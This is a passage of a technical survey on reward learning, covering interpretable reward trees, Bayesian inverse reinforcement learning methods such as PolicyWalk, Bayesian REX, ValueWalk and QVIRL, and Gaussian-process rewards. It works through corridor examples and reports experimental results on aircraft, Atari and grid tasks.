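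None of the trees learned from people's preferences split on an action, so all of them were state-only rewards. Bewley and Lecue are reluctant to generalise from this result. The videos may have contributed to it, since it is easier to see where a spacecraft is than how hard its engines are working.

### Trees against neural networks in aircraft handling

In a more demanding test, the 2023 aircraft study had an agent fly a simulated jet in three tasks: joining another jet in formation, chasing one that turned at random, and approaching a runway. Engineers helped choose 30 features, such as distance, altitude and roll. For each task, Bewley and colleagues used a hand-written reward to generate 1,000 error-free preferences between 200 trajectories, and repeated the experiment ten times.

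The new version also grows the tree differently, choosing the split that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted preferences instead of the one that most reduces the squared error. *Reward Learning with Trees*, an earlier version of the study, also tried a criterion that accounted for the strength of each preference, but that criterion was much slower and overfitted more.

The table shows each agent's median loss in performance compared with an agent trained on the true reward. A loss of 100% matches a random policy, and a negative loss means the agent did better than the one trained on the true reward.

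| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splits | Tree, original splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | 0.0% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| Chase | −3.0% | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| Landing approach | 1.4% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

The trees had about 20 leaves and came fairly close to the networks in performance. They did worst in the formation task, where the true reward is a weighted sum of three features, which trees represent badly. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes less linear, but three tasks that also differ in other ways are not enough to establish this.

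In the formation and landing tasks, the trees with new splits predicted the preferences better than the networks, but agents trained on them performed worse. This may be because a tree gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf, so an agent gains nothing from small improvements that keep it in the same leaf.

Performance dropped significantly for both kinds of model only when more than about 20% of the preferences were wrong, and both worked reasonably well with a quarter of the data. These results are encouraging for learning from human preferences, although people's mistakes may be less random than the simulated ones.

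Bewley and colleagues then examined the best chase tree, which had 17 leaves. The true reward heavily penalises flying below an altitude of 50. The tree had a split at this threshold, and its agent flew below it in only 8 of 500 flights. The true reward also favours staying at a distance of 20 from the other jet. The tree did not capture this, since the shortest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. It also used features that are not in the true reward, such as closing speed, though these may have helped the agent learn.

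One leaf gave a high reward for being far from the other jet. It contained a single step, from one of the best flights, so its reward came from that flight's score. The researchers could also trace the penalty for low altitude back to individual preferences. In 49 comparisons, one flight had visited the low-altitude leaf and the other had visited the leaf next to it, and the second flight was preferred every time. With a neural network, there is no equally direct way to find the data behind a particular reward.

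### Soft splits trained by gradient descent

A program that grows a tree one split at a time needs meaningful features to split on. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, instead fix the shape of the tree and train all of it at once, which also works with images. Each split sends a state x left with probability

p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b)),

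where σ is the logistic function, w and b are learned, and β sets how sharp the split is. For Atari games, they add a small convolutional layer to each split. The tree's reward is the average of its leaf rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. This changes smoothly with w and b, so gradient descent can adjust them to make the observed preferences as probable as possible.

With soft splits, every leaf contributes to every reward, which makes the tree hard to read. Kalra and Brown therefore also harden the tree by using only the most probable leaf. Suppose a tree has two leaves with rewards 0 and 1. States that reach the second leaf with probabilities 0.49, 0.51 and 0.9 have soft rewards of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.9, but hard rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The hard reward doesn't increase as an agent approaches the boundary or moves further past it. Hardening can discard more information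 in deep trees. If each of four splits sends a state one way with probability 0.6, the most probable leaf has a probability of only 13%, so hardening ignores leaves with a combined probability of 87%.

Kalra and Brown measured the loss in performance on grids of handwritten digits, where a cell's reward is the value of its digit, and on two Atari games. They report the digit results as percentages of the best possible return and the Atari results as game scores averaged over the middle half of the runs. Some Atari trees had leaves that no state reached, so Kalra and Brown also tried a penalty that encourages each split to send equal numbers of states down each branch.

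| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–3 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0–9 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout | 12.8 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Breakout, balanced splits | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |
| Beam Rider, balanced splits | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

Hardening the trees reduced performance only slightly on the digits. On Atari, it lowered the score in three of four comparisons, and even the soft trees scored well below the network. Kalra and Brown suspect that the hardened rewards give the agent too little guidance.

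The trees were more useful for finding faults. In CartPole, an agent must keep a pole balanced on a cart and the cart on its track. The training trajectories came from a random policy that usually dropped the pole long before the cart reached the end of the track. The resulting four-leaf tree rewarded keeping the pole upright but had no clear boundary for the cart's position. Agents trained on the hardened tree scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting point. When they started at the edge of the track, they scored 7.7, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. A neural network had the same fault, but its users would have discovered it only after training an agent.

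In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with missing bricks rather than the moment when the ball breaks one, so an agent keeps collecting rewards for bricks it broke long ago. In Beam Rider, the tree gave a low reward to the yellow flash that appears when the agent destroys an enemy, probably because the screen also flashes yellow when the agent loses a life. Agents trained with this tree hid at one side of the screen and never fired.

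More recent methods use hard splits again, but they compare items instead of trajectories, so they have no score to divide among steps. *DT-PBO* (2025) learns a tree directly from pairwise comparisons. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours splits that consistently put the preferred item on the same side, and uses uncertainty about the leaves to choose the next question. Suppose a person prefers the middle of three designs, then the left, then the right. A split between left and middle scores 0, because one comparison favours each side. A split between middle and right scores 2/3, because both comparisons across it favour the same side.

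### How readable the trees are

Readability depends on the inputs as well as the size of the tree. Bewley and colleagues consider 20 leaves easy to read, but Kalra and Brown found a digit tree with only 16 leaves hard to interpret. Each split in the aircraft tree compares one named feature with a threshold, such as altitude below 50, whereas each split in the digit tree uses a weighted sum of 784 pixels. Heatmaps of these weights were understandable in a tree with four leaves. For Atari, Kalra and Brown had to infer what each split did from the screens it sent most strongly to either side. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) instead handles complex inputs by basing the reward on concepts people understand, such as helpfulness and correctness.

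*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists Bewley and Lecue's tree among interpretable rewards, but none of the three experimental studies measured whether people understand the trees. One study surveyed 62 people, who supplied preferences and rated the difficulty of the tasks but were not asked to read a tree. In the other two, the preferences were synthetic and the researchers interpreted the trees themselves, already knowing the true reward, which makes a missing rule much easier to notice. Similarly, *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), which uses trees as controllers, assumes that fewer nodes make a tree easier to interpret.

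Researchers could directly test how much a learned tree helps people by showing them the tree without the true reward, then asking them to predict what the agent will do or to find a planted fault. They would compare these answers with those of people who saw only the agent's behaviour.

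## Probability distributions over candidate rewards

A tree, a network or a set of weights represents one reward, even when the demonstrations fit many. Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidates and gives each one a probability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the approach.

As in BNP-FIRL, the learner starts with a prior over the candidates. The likelihood is the probability that an expert with a given candidate reward would act as the recorded expert did. Multiplying the two for each candidate, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior. For a Boltzmann expert,

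P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s,a'))].

The product runs over the recorded steps, the sum runs over the actions a' available in s, and Q* gives the optimal values under the candidate reward R.

### Three candidates in the corridor

Suppose the learner considers two rewards for the corridor. One gives 1 for each step in cell 3, and the other gives 1 for each step in cell 1. Each has a prior probability of 0.5. With β = 1, an expert in cell 2 goes right 85% of the time if its goal is cell 3 and 15% of the time if its goal is cell 1. One recorded step to the right raises the probability that the goal is cell 3 from 0.5 to 0.85. A second raises it to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97.

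The learner is less sure if it also considers the zero reward, under which the expert goes right half the time. The table starts from equal probabilities for the three candidates:

| Candidate | Goes right in cell 2 | Prior | One step right | Two steps right | One right, one left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in cell 3 | 85% | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Goal in cell 1 | 15% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
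| Zero reward | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The first step right leaves the zero reward's probability unchanged, and cell 3 reaches 96% only after six steps right in a row. In the last column, after one step each way, the learner with two candidates is back at 50% for each. It can't conclude that the expert may not care, because a posterior only compares the candidates that the prior includes.

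Ramachandran and Amir write the denominator of the likelihood as a constant, but it depends on the reward. If the learner treated it as constant, a single recorded step would make (5, 5, 6) about e⁵⁰ times more probable than (0, 0, 1), although both rewards produce the same behaviour. Later papers write the denominator out as a sum.

A posterior can be defined over any of the functional forms described so far. Ramachandran and Amir define theirs over a table with one reward per state, BNP-FIRL uses one over conjunctions, and other methods use one over linear weights or the output of a network. A designer could also define one over the leaf values of a reward tree. Making a method Bayesian doesn't make the reward more expressive. For example, with position as the only feature, a distribution over weights still can't represent a preference for cell 2.

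### What the prior decides

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the designer knows only the range of the rewards. If most states probably have rewards near zero, they suggest a Gaussian or a Laplace prior. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak at zero, so it favours rewards with few non-zero entries. For tasks with a goal, they propose a Beta prior, which puts most of its probability near the lowest and highest possible rewards.

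All of these priors treat each state separately. An Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, can make neighbouring states likely to have similar rewards. "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested it on simulated adventure games, where neighbouring states differ in one fact, such as whether a door is locked. That fact often makes no difference, for instance once the player has the treasure. The rewards learned with the Ising prior were significantly closer to the true ones than those learned with uniform or Gaussian priors.

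More demonstrations usually make the prior less important, but only for the parts of the reward that affect behaviour. With unlimited demonstrations and a known β, the learner in the corridor finds out only that the reward is (c, c, c + 1) for some c, and everything it believes about c comes from the prior:

| Prior for each cell | Posterior after unlimited demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | every c from −1 to 0 equally probable, mean reward (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |
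| Gaussian, mean 0 | most probable and mean reward both (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67) |
| Laplace, centred on 0 | most probable reward (0, 0, 1) |

The Laplace prior finds the true reward because that reward happens to have two zeros. Here the differences are harmless.

In the corridor with bouncing walls, the choice of prior can matter. The expert's choices there show only that cell 3 is worth 1 more than cell 1. Suppose someone puts the old walls back and an agent starts in cell 1. If the prior is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 for each cell, the posterior probability that the agent should stay in cell 1 rather than go to cell 3 is practically zero. With a standard deviation of 10, it is 22%, because cell 2's reward might be low enough to make the trip a mistake. More demonstrations with bouncing walls would not change either figure. The posterior at least shows this uncertainty, which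 a single learned reward would hide.

### The best policy on average

An agent has to choose one policy even when there are several candidate rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the highest expected value over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward. This holds because a policy's feature expectations don't depend on the reward, so its average value over the candidates equals its value under the mean reward.

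With two candidate rewards, the mean reward in the corridor after one step right is (0.15, 0, 0.85). An agent that starts in cell 1 and always goes right earns 8.1 if the goal is cell 3 and 1 if it is cell 1, for a probability-weighted average of 7.0. A single calculation with the mean reward also gives 7.0. Staying in cell 1 averages 1.5. The theorem assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts.

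### PolicyWalk and its cost

With three candidates, a learner can calculate every probability. A table of rewards has infinitely many candidates, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior instead. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. It starts from a random reward and its optimal policy, then repeats these steps:

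- propose a neighbouring reward on a grid, for instance by changing one state's reward slightly
- compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed reward
- if some action now beats the policy's choice, find the new optimal policy, starting from the old one
- move to the proposed reward with probability min(1, ratio), where the ratio compares its posterior probability with the current reward's.

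Suppose the walk is at (0, 0, 1), the learner has seen two steps right in cell 2, and the prior is uniform. The algorithm proposes (0, 0, 0.9), under which the expert would go right 82% of the time instead of 85%. The posterior ratio is (0.823/0.847)² = 0.95, so the walk moves there with probability 0.95. Going right is still optimal everywhere, so the algorithm doesn't need to plan again.

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect experts. It recovered rewards and policies much closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. They proved that, with a uniform prior and N states, the walk needs about N² log(1/ε) steps to come within ε of the posterior, but the proof requires the largest reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They consider this harmless because a designer can scale the rewards back up afterwards. With β fixed,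 however, smaller rewards imply a noisier expert, so the demonstrations provide less evidence about which candidate is right.

Planning is the larger obstacle, because each proposal needs new Q-values and, when the optimal policy changes, a new plan. In a video game, that means training an agent. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single sample for an Atari game takes more than ten hours on a GPU. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

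### The single most probable reward

One way to save computation is to look only for the peak of the posterior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) searches for it by gradient ascent. The method still has to plan, but it takes far fewer steps than a sampler. It also stores each optimal policy with the region of rewards for which that policy is optimal, and reuses the policy whenever the search returns to that region. Reusing policies made the method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

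The MAP view also connects Bayesian IRL to older methods, whose penalties correspond to priors over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's linear program finds the MAP reward under a Laplace prior, if the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's whole policy. Choi and Kim used other likelihoods to obtain similar results for maximum-entropy IRL and for maximum margin planning without its margin term.

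Choi and Kim argue that the MAP reward is better than the mean reward and takes less computation to find. In their example, five states form a chain, with a true reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action usually moves right, and the other returns to the left end. The expert always chooses the first action. The data include this choice once for every state, but the optimal policy for the mean reward still chooses the second action at the left end, whereas the MAP reward gives the expert's policy.

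The conflict comes partly from the prior, which Choi and Kim centred on the true rewards but limited to rewards between 0 and 1. This limit makes the prior averages about 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right, so the left end looks almost as good. The rest comes from the assumption that experts make mistakes, which lets the learner discount the behaviour it observed. If the learner assumed that the expert never errs, every remaining candidate would satisfy the linear inequalities that make the expert's actions optimal. The mean of those candidates would too, so the conflict couldn't arise.

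Their experiments on grids mostly favour the MAP reward. The table shows how much value an agent lost by following each learned reward:

| Grid and number of weights | Gaussian prior: mean | Gaussian prior: MAP | Uniform prior: mean | Uniform prior: MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24, 36 weights | 2.21 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24×24, 144 weights | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32×32, 64 weights | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
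| 32×32, 256 weights | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

Choi and Kim drew the true weights from the Gaussian prior. With the uniform prior, the MAP weights were farther from the true weights than the mean weights were in all four rows. This is probably because larger rewards make an optimal expert's actions more likely, and a uniform prior doesn't penalize larger rewards within its limit.

In a simulated car race, an expert who liked speed took 20 steps to reach the goal, an agent with the MAP reward took 25, and an agent with the mean reward took 33. Both learned rewards overstated the value of speed relative to the goal, the mean reward slightly more so.

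### Comparisons instead of actions

Brown and colleagues remove planning from the likelihood altogether. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from ranked trajectories. The probability that a person prefers trajectory j to trajectory i is

exp(β R(j)) / [exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j))],

where R(i) and R(j) are the trajectories' total rewards. Checking a candidate reward then only requires adding up rewards along recorded trajectories.

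To make this fast for Atari, the method first trains a network to summarise each screen in 64 features, using tasks such as predicting the next screen or the action taken between two screens. It then freezes the network, defines the reward as a weighted sum of the features, and puts the posterior over the weights. Because the features are frozen, the program computes each trajectory's feature totals only once, and each proposal needs only a few multiplications. With 12 trajectories and 66 comparisons, it drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. The posterior covers only the final weights, so it doesn't capture uncertainty about whether the frozen features omit something important.

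Brown and colleagues trained agents on the mean reward, and these agents outscored the best of the 12 trajectories in all five games tested. They also scored higher than agents trained on the MAP reward in three games, including 488 against 135 in the racing game Enduro, and only slightly lower in the other two. So the MAP reward, which Choi and Kim preferred, isn't the better choice for every problem.

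Bayesian REX needs comparisons that cover both good and bad behaviour. In small grids with more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings, it used automatic comparisons that ranked every demonstration above random behaviour, and standard Bayesian IRL did significantly better.

### Starting from the Q-values

Other methods also learn from actions but start from Q-values and derive a reward from them without planning, as IQ-Learn does. For a Boltzmann expert, the inverse Bellman relation uses an ordinary maximum instead of IQ-Learn's soft maximum.

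*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gatsis and colleagues, 2024) presents ValueWalk, a sampler whose proposals change the Q-values. It computes the likelihood directly from the Q-values and the prior probability from the reward they imply, so it never has to plan. But ValueWalk is still a random walk, which needs many samples and works poorly when there are many unknowns.

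Variational inference replaces the walk with optimisation. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and a program adjusts the parameters until the distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to IRL in a method called AVRIL. One network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state-action pair, and another outputs the Q-values. Training maximises the sum of three terms:

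- the log-probability of the expert's actions under the Q-values
- minus the distance between the reward distribution and the prior
- λ times the log-probability, under the reward distribution, of the rewards that the Q-values imply.

*X-KD* (2026), a paper on training language models to imitate other models, explains that AVRIL needs the third term because the expert's actions enter the objective only through the Q-values. Without this term, those actions would not affect the reward distribution.

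The weakness is that the Q-network gives one value per entry, which implies one reward per entry. In the simplest case, narrowing the reward distribution to a standard deviation σ around that reward improves the third term by λ log(1/σ) and worsens the second by log(1/σ). If λ is above 1, the best σ is zero, however few demonstrations there are. The width of the distribution then depends more on the choice of λ than on the demonstrations.

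*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports this in practice, though with different thresholds. On a three-by-three grid, λ = 0.1 left the reward distribution close to the prior, while λ = 0.5 shrank its standard deviation below 0.001 in eight of the nine states. Samples from ValueWalk suggested that the correct values were between 40 and 64.

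QVIRL puts the distribution on the Q-values. A network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a list of coordinates for each state-action pair, and pairs with nearby coordinates have strongly correlated Q-values. These correlations are essential because the learner may be able to estimate the gap between the Q-values of left and right precisely, but not either value on its own. In the corridor, for example, adding 5 to every reward adds 50 to every Q-value without changing the expert's behaviour. If both Q-values have a standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation of the gap is 7.1 when they are uncorrelated and 0.7 when their correlation is 0.99.

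QVIRL uses approximate formulas for the two quantities it can't calculate exactly. One treats the maximum of several uncertain Q-values as a Gaussian, so the implied reward is Gaussian too. The other averages the expert's choice probabilities over the uncertainty in the Q-values. For example, if the Q-value gap in cell 2 is known to be exactly 1.71, the expert goes right 85% of the time. If the gap instead has a mean of 1.71 and a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives 76%.

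Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random grids with 64 cells, using five short demonstrations in each. The policy scores below run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the best possible policy:

| Method | 90% intervals that contain the true reward | Score of the policy for the mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 |

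AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow. This comparison comes from a competing group, but that group gave AVRIL access to the dynamics and chose the λ that worked best on separate grids. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports unreliable uncertainty estimates from a variational method, and uses PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead. Chan and van der Schaar describe AVRIL as a way of learning a policy, with the reward acting as a regulariser. The narrow intervals may not matter to a designer who only wants the policy.

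QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from screen images and 20 demonstrations, with about 20,000 training updates per run. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, which gives no distribution. These scores show that the method scales, but they don't show that its intervals are accurate, because nobody has an exact posterior for Atari to compare them with. Bajgar and colleagues designed a separate prior for each game by hand.

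### Avoiding bad outcomes

The mean reward doesn't show how much the candidate rewards differ. Suppose the learner's corridor has a fourth cell that the expert's corridor lacked, and the learner thinks the reward in cell 4 is equally likely to be 5 or −2. An agent in cell 3 can stay there for a total reward of 10, or move to cell 4 and stay there for a total of either 46 or −17. Moving has the higher average, 14.5, but a cautious agent would stay in cell 3.

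Conditional value at risk (CVaR) makes this caution precise. At the 10% level, it is a policy's average value over the worst 10% of the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues optimised CVaR on the random grids, but it rose only slightly. With ValueWalk, it rose from 59.9 to 62.1. With QVIRL, it rose from 49.0 to 49.7, while the score under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9. The policy that was optimal for the true reward had a CVaR of −4.1. It crossed cells that the demonstrations never covered, where the posterior included large negative rewards.

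A posterior can also be used to bound how much a given policy might lose. Suppose the two candidate goals are cell 1 and cell 3, and the learner has seen the demonstrator take one step right. Always going right from cell 1 loses nothing if the goal is cell 3 and 9 if it is cell 1. The probability that the loss is zero is still below 95%, but a second observed step right raises it to at least 95%.

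Brown and colleagues calculate a similar bound for Atari, the 5th percentile of a policy's total reward over the posterior. They tested it on agents that do nothing, which can survive for a long time and collect a small learned reward at every step:

| Game and policy | Predicted mean | 5th percentile | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
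| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the MAP reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

In both games, the mean rates the idle agent above the partly trained one, and the 5th percentile corrects this. But in Breakout, the percentile also rates the best-playing agent lowest. The best of the 12 trajectories scored only 32, so the learner had no evidence about play at that agent's level. Brown and colleagues added one trajectory from the MAP agent, ranked above the original 12, and one from the idle agent, ranked below them. The MAP agent's 5th percentile rose to 289, and the idle agent's mean fell to −5. A low percentile can mean that a policy is bad or only that it is unfamiliar, and a few more comparisons can help distinguish the two.

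### Choosing what to ask the expert

Those extra rankings are a simple case of active learning, in which the learner chooses its own data. The learner can use the posterior to find the question that would help most. If two candidates in the corridor are equally probable, the learner could ask what the expert does in cell 2, where the expert would go right 85% of the time under one candidate and 15% under the other. In cell 1, the figures are 69% and 29%. An answer about cell 2 provides 0.38 bits of information about the goal on average, and an answer about cell 1 provides 0.12.

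Bajgar and colleagues applied this rule to their random grids, where the learner could choose the starting cell for each of up to 30 short demonstrations. QVIRL did almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten demonstrations. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task too large for ValueWalk, QVIRL learned much faster from chosen starting points than from random ones.

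### When the model of the expert is wrong

All these probabilities depend on what the learner assumes about the expert. Suppose the corridor expert has β = 1, but the learner assumes β = 5 and so expects almost no mistakes. The expert's first recorded step in cell 2 is to the left 15% of the time. When that happens, a learner with two candidates lowers the probability of cell 3 to 0.0002, whereas with the correct β it would be 0.15.

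More data can make this worse. Suppose the expert goes right on 17 of 20 visits to cell 2, and the zero reward is again a candidate. Under β = 5, an expert who wants cell 3 is so unlikely to step left three times that the odds favour the zero reward over the cell 3 reward by more than 100,000 to 1. Under β = 1, the odds would favour the cell 3 reward by about 220 to 1.

The error is less damaging when the prior allows rewards of any size. The learner can then infer (0, 0, 0.2), which has the same optimal policy as (0, 0, 1) and produces the same behaviour with β = 5 as (0, 0, 1) does with β = 1. Comparing the learner's most probable candidate with the recorded behaviour can also reveal the error. An expert with zero reward would go right on 17 or more of 20 visits only about once in 800 cases, so that candidate explains the data badly.

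Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with four values of β, ranging from a random expert to an optimal one, and tried every combination of true and assumed value. With few demonstrations, QVIRL performed best when the assumed expert was noisier than the real one. With more demonstrations, using the correct β became more important. They found it better to slightly underestimate the expert's reliability than to overestimate it, and they suggest that future methods estimate β along with the Q-values.

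The accuracy test on the random grids does not measure this kind of error, because the simulated experts were Boltzmann experts with the β that the learner assumed, and the true rewards came from the learner's prior. The good intervals show that QVIRL approximates the posterior well, but a person may not fit the model at all.

People are known to depart from the Boltzmann model when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to reach one of three goals on a grid, either just to get there or to show a partner which goal was correct. The people showing a partner took a route that ruled out the other goals on 1.82 of every 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. In a second experiment, with safe and dangerous coloured tiles, those who were showing took detours across safe tiles and walked in loops on them. A Boltzmann expert who only wanted to reach the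 goal would rarely do this.

Even so, a standard IRL algorithm that assumed ordinary behaviour learned more accurate rewards from the people who were showing. The detours gave it evidence about tiles that an efficient route would have missed. The algorithm returned a single reward, so the experiment didn't test whether a posterior based on the same wrong assumption would have been too confident.

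## Gaussian-process rewards

A Gaussian process links the rewards of similar states, whereas most of the priors that Ramachandran and Amir suggested treat each state separately. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution, and similar points tend to have similar values. Each function is a possible reward, usually a non-linear one, so a Gaussian process provides both a form for the reward and a distribution over rewards.

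A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the rewards at two sets of feature values, x and x'. A common choice is

k(x,x') = τ² exp(−½ Σ λ_j (x_j − x'_j)²), summing over features j.

Here τ² is the variance of each reward before the learner has any data, and λ_j is the relevance weight of feature j. If λ_j is zero, states that differ only in feature j must have the same reward. If λ_j is large, the rewards of states that differ even slightly in that feature can vary almost independently.

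Given the rewards u at some known points, the mean prediction at a new point x is k_x K⁻¹ u. K contains the covariances among the known points, and k_x those between x and the known points. Suppose the only feature in the corridor is the cell number, τ² and λ are both 1, and the rewards in cells 1 and 3 are known to be 0 and 1. Neighbouring cells have a covariance of exp(−0.5) = 0.61, and cells 1 and 3 have one of exp(−2) = 0.14. Cell 2 is equally far from both, so the formula reduces to 0.61 × (0 + 1)/(1 + 0.14), or about 0.53. The result depends on the relevance weight:

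| Relevance weight of cell number | Predicted reward in cell 2 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

With a weight of 1, the prediction for a fourth cell would be 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.79. For a sixth cell it would be 0.01, with a standard deviation of 1.00. Far from the known points, the prediction goes back to the prior.

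### How GPIRL learns rewards and relevance weights

Levine and colleagues brought this model into IRL in 2011, a year after FIRL, with an algorithm called GPIRL. Its unknowns are τ², the relevance weights and the rewards at a set of chosen points. It works as follows:

- choose the points, normally the feature values of every state in the demonstrations plus some random states
- guess the rewards at these points and the relevance weights
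- predict the reward in every state with the mean formula
- compute the soft-optimal policy for those rewards and the log-probability it gives to the expert's actions
- add the log-probability of the guessed rewards and weights under the Gaussian process
- adjust all the unknowns together to increase the total, and repeat from the prediction step.

The quantity to maximise is

log P(demonstrations | r) − ½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log |K| + log P(τ², λ),

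leaving out a constant. The second term penalises different rewards at points that the kernel treats as similar. The third favours simple kernels, because the determinant |K| is small when few features matter. For example, if an expert slows down near police cars and ignores motorcycles, lowering the weight on motorcycles doesn't make the demonstrations less probable, and it improves the third term.

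To use the reward in a new environment, the program computes the features of the new states and applies the same formula. It needs no new demonstrations as long as the features still mean the same thing.

This kernel produces smooth rewards, which suit an expert who relaxes gradually as a police car gets farther away but not one who obeys a strict two-length limit. To represent a strict limit, Levine and colleagues first pass each feature through an S-shaped curve with a learned centre and width. With a centre of 2 and a width of 0.25, distances of 1, 3 and 5 become 0.02, 0.98 and 1.00. The reward can then change sharply around 2 and stay nearly level beyond 3. Learning the curve makes the optimisation get stuck at poor solutions more often, so they restart it several times from random values.

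### Why unobserved rewards cause trouble

In ordinary Gaussian-process regression, the outputs are measurements, so a kernel that treats all points as identical fits badly because the measurements differ. GPIRL has no reward measurements, so it can change the rewards to suit the kernel.

Suppose there are two points and τ² is 1. As the relevance weights shrink towards zero, the correlation between the two rewards approaches 1 and |K| approaches 0. The term −½ log |K| then grows without limit, from 2.0 at a correlation of 0.99 to 6.6 at 0.999999 and beyond. If both rewards are zero, the second term is zero too. The demonstrations become less probable, since a step right in cell 2 has a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.85, but this lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.53 per step. However many steps the learner has recorded, −½ log |K| exceeds the total loss once the correlation is close enough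 to 1. The zero reward, which Ng and Russell's conditions couldn't exclude either, would therefore score best.

Levine and colleagues prevent this in two ways. They assume a little noise in the positions of the points, which multiplies the covariance between different points by exp(−0.005 Σ λ_j). Two points that differ only in irrelevant features then have a correlation slightly below 1. The noise has no effect if all the weights go to zero, so they also subtract half the sum of the squared entries of K⁻¹. For two points with a correlation of 0.99, this penalty is about 5,000, while the gain from the determinant is only 2.0. A further penalty, Σ log(1 + λ_j), pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero.

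### Grids, highways and human drivers

Levine and colleagues introduced objectworld, the coloured grid that Choi and Kim later used, to test GPIRL. The expert was soft-optimal, each demonstration lasted eight steps, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. GPIRL needed only 16 demonstrations, or 128 recorded actions, to learn rewards that consistently produced policies as good as those from the true reward. With 32 demonstrations, it kept performing well as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, even though only two of the 24 distance features in the 12-colour grid mattered.

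FIRL and linear maximum-entropy IRL improved with more data but still did worse than the Gaussian-process method. The linear method couldn't represent the reward, even with a Laplace prior to suppress irrelevant features. FIRL returned an overly complicated reward under which the expert's mistakes would have been optimal. Abbeel and Ng's method, MMP, MMPBoost and LEARCH all did worse than these three.

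The tests favoured GPIRL somewhat. Levine and colleagues deliberately chose rewards that are hard for linear methods, and they expect maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when good linear features are available. The simulated expert also made the kind of mistakes GPIRL assumes, while FIRL assumes the expert makes none.

Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the objectworld experiment with the same software and settings. With continuous features, GPIRL did much better than linear maximum-entropy IRL when given more than eight demonstrations, but the two performed similarly with fewer. They also tested a linear method that learns how random the expert is in each state. It beat GPIRL with discrete features and fewer than 32 demonstrations, so a better model of the expert's mistakes can help more than a flexible reward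 when data are scarce.

The driver in the highway test goes as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of the police. With discrete features, GPIRL was only modestly better than earlier methods on the training road but much better on new ones. The earlier methods had found rewards that worked on the training road without identifying the features behind the driver's choices. This is a good reason to test rewards in new environments even when the dynamics stay the same.

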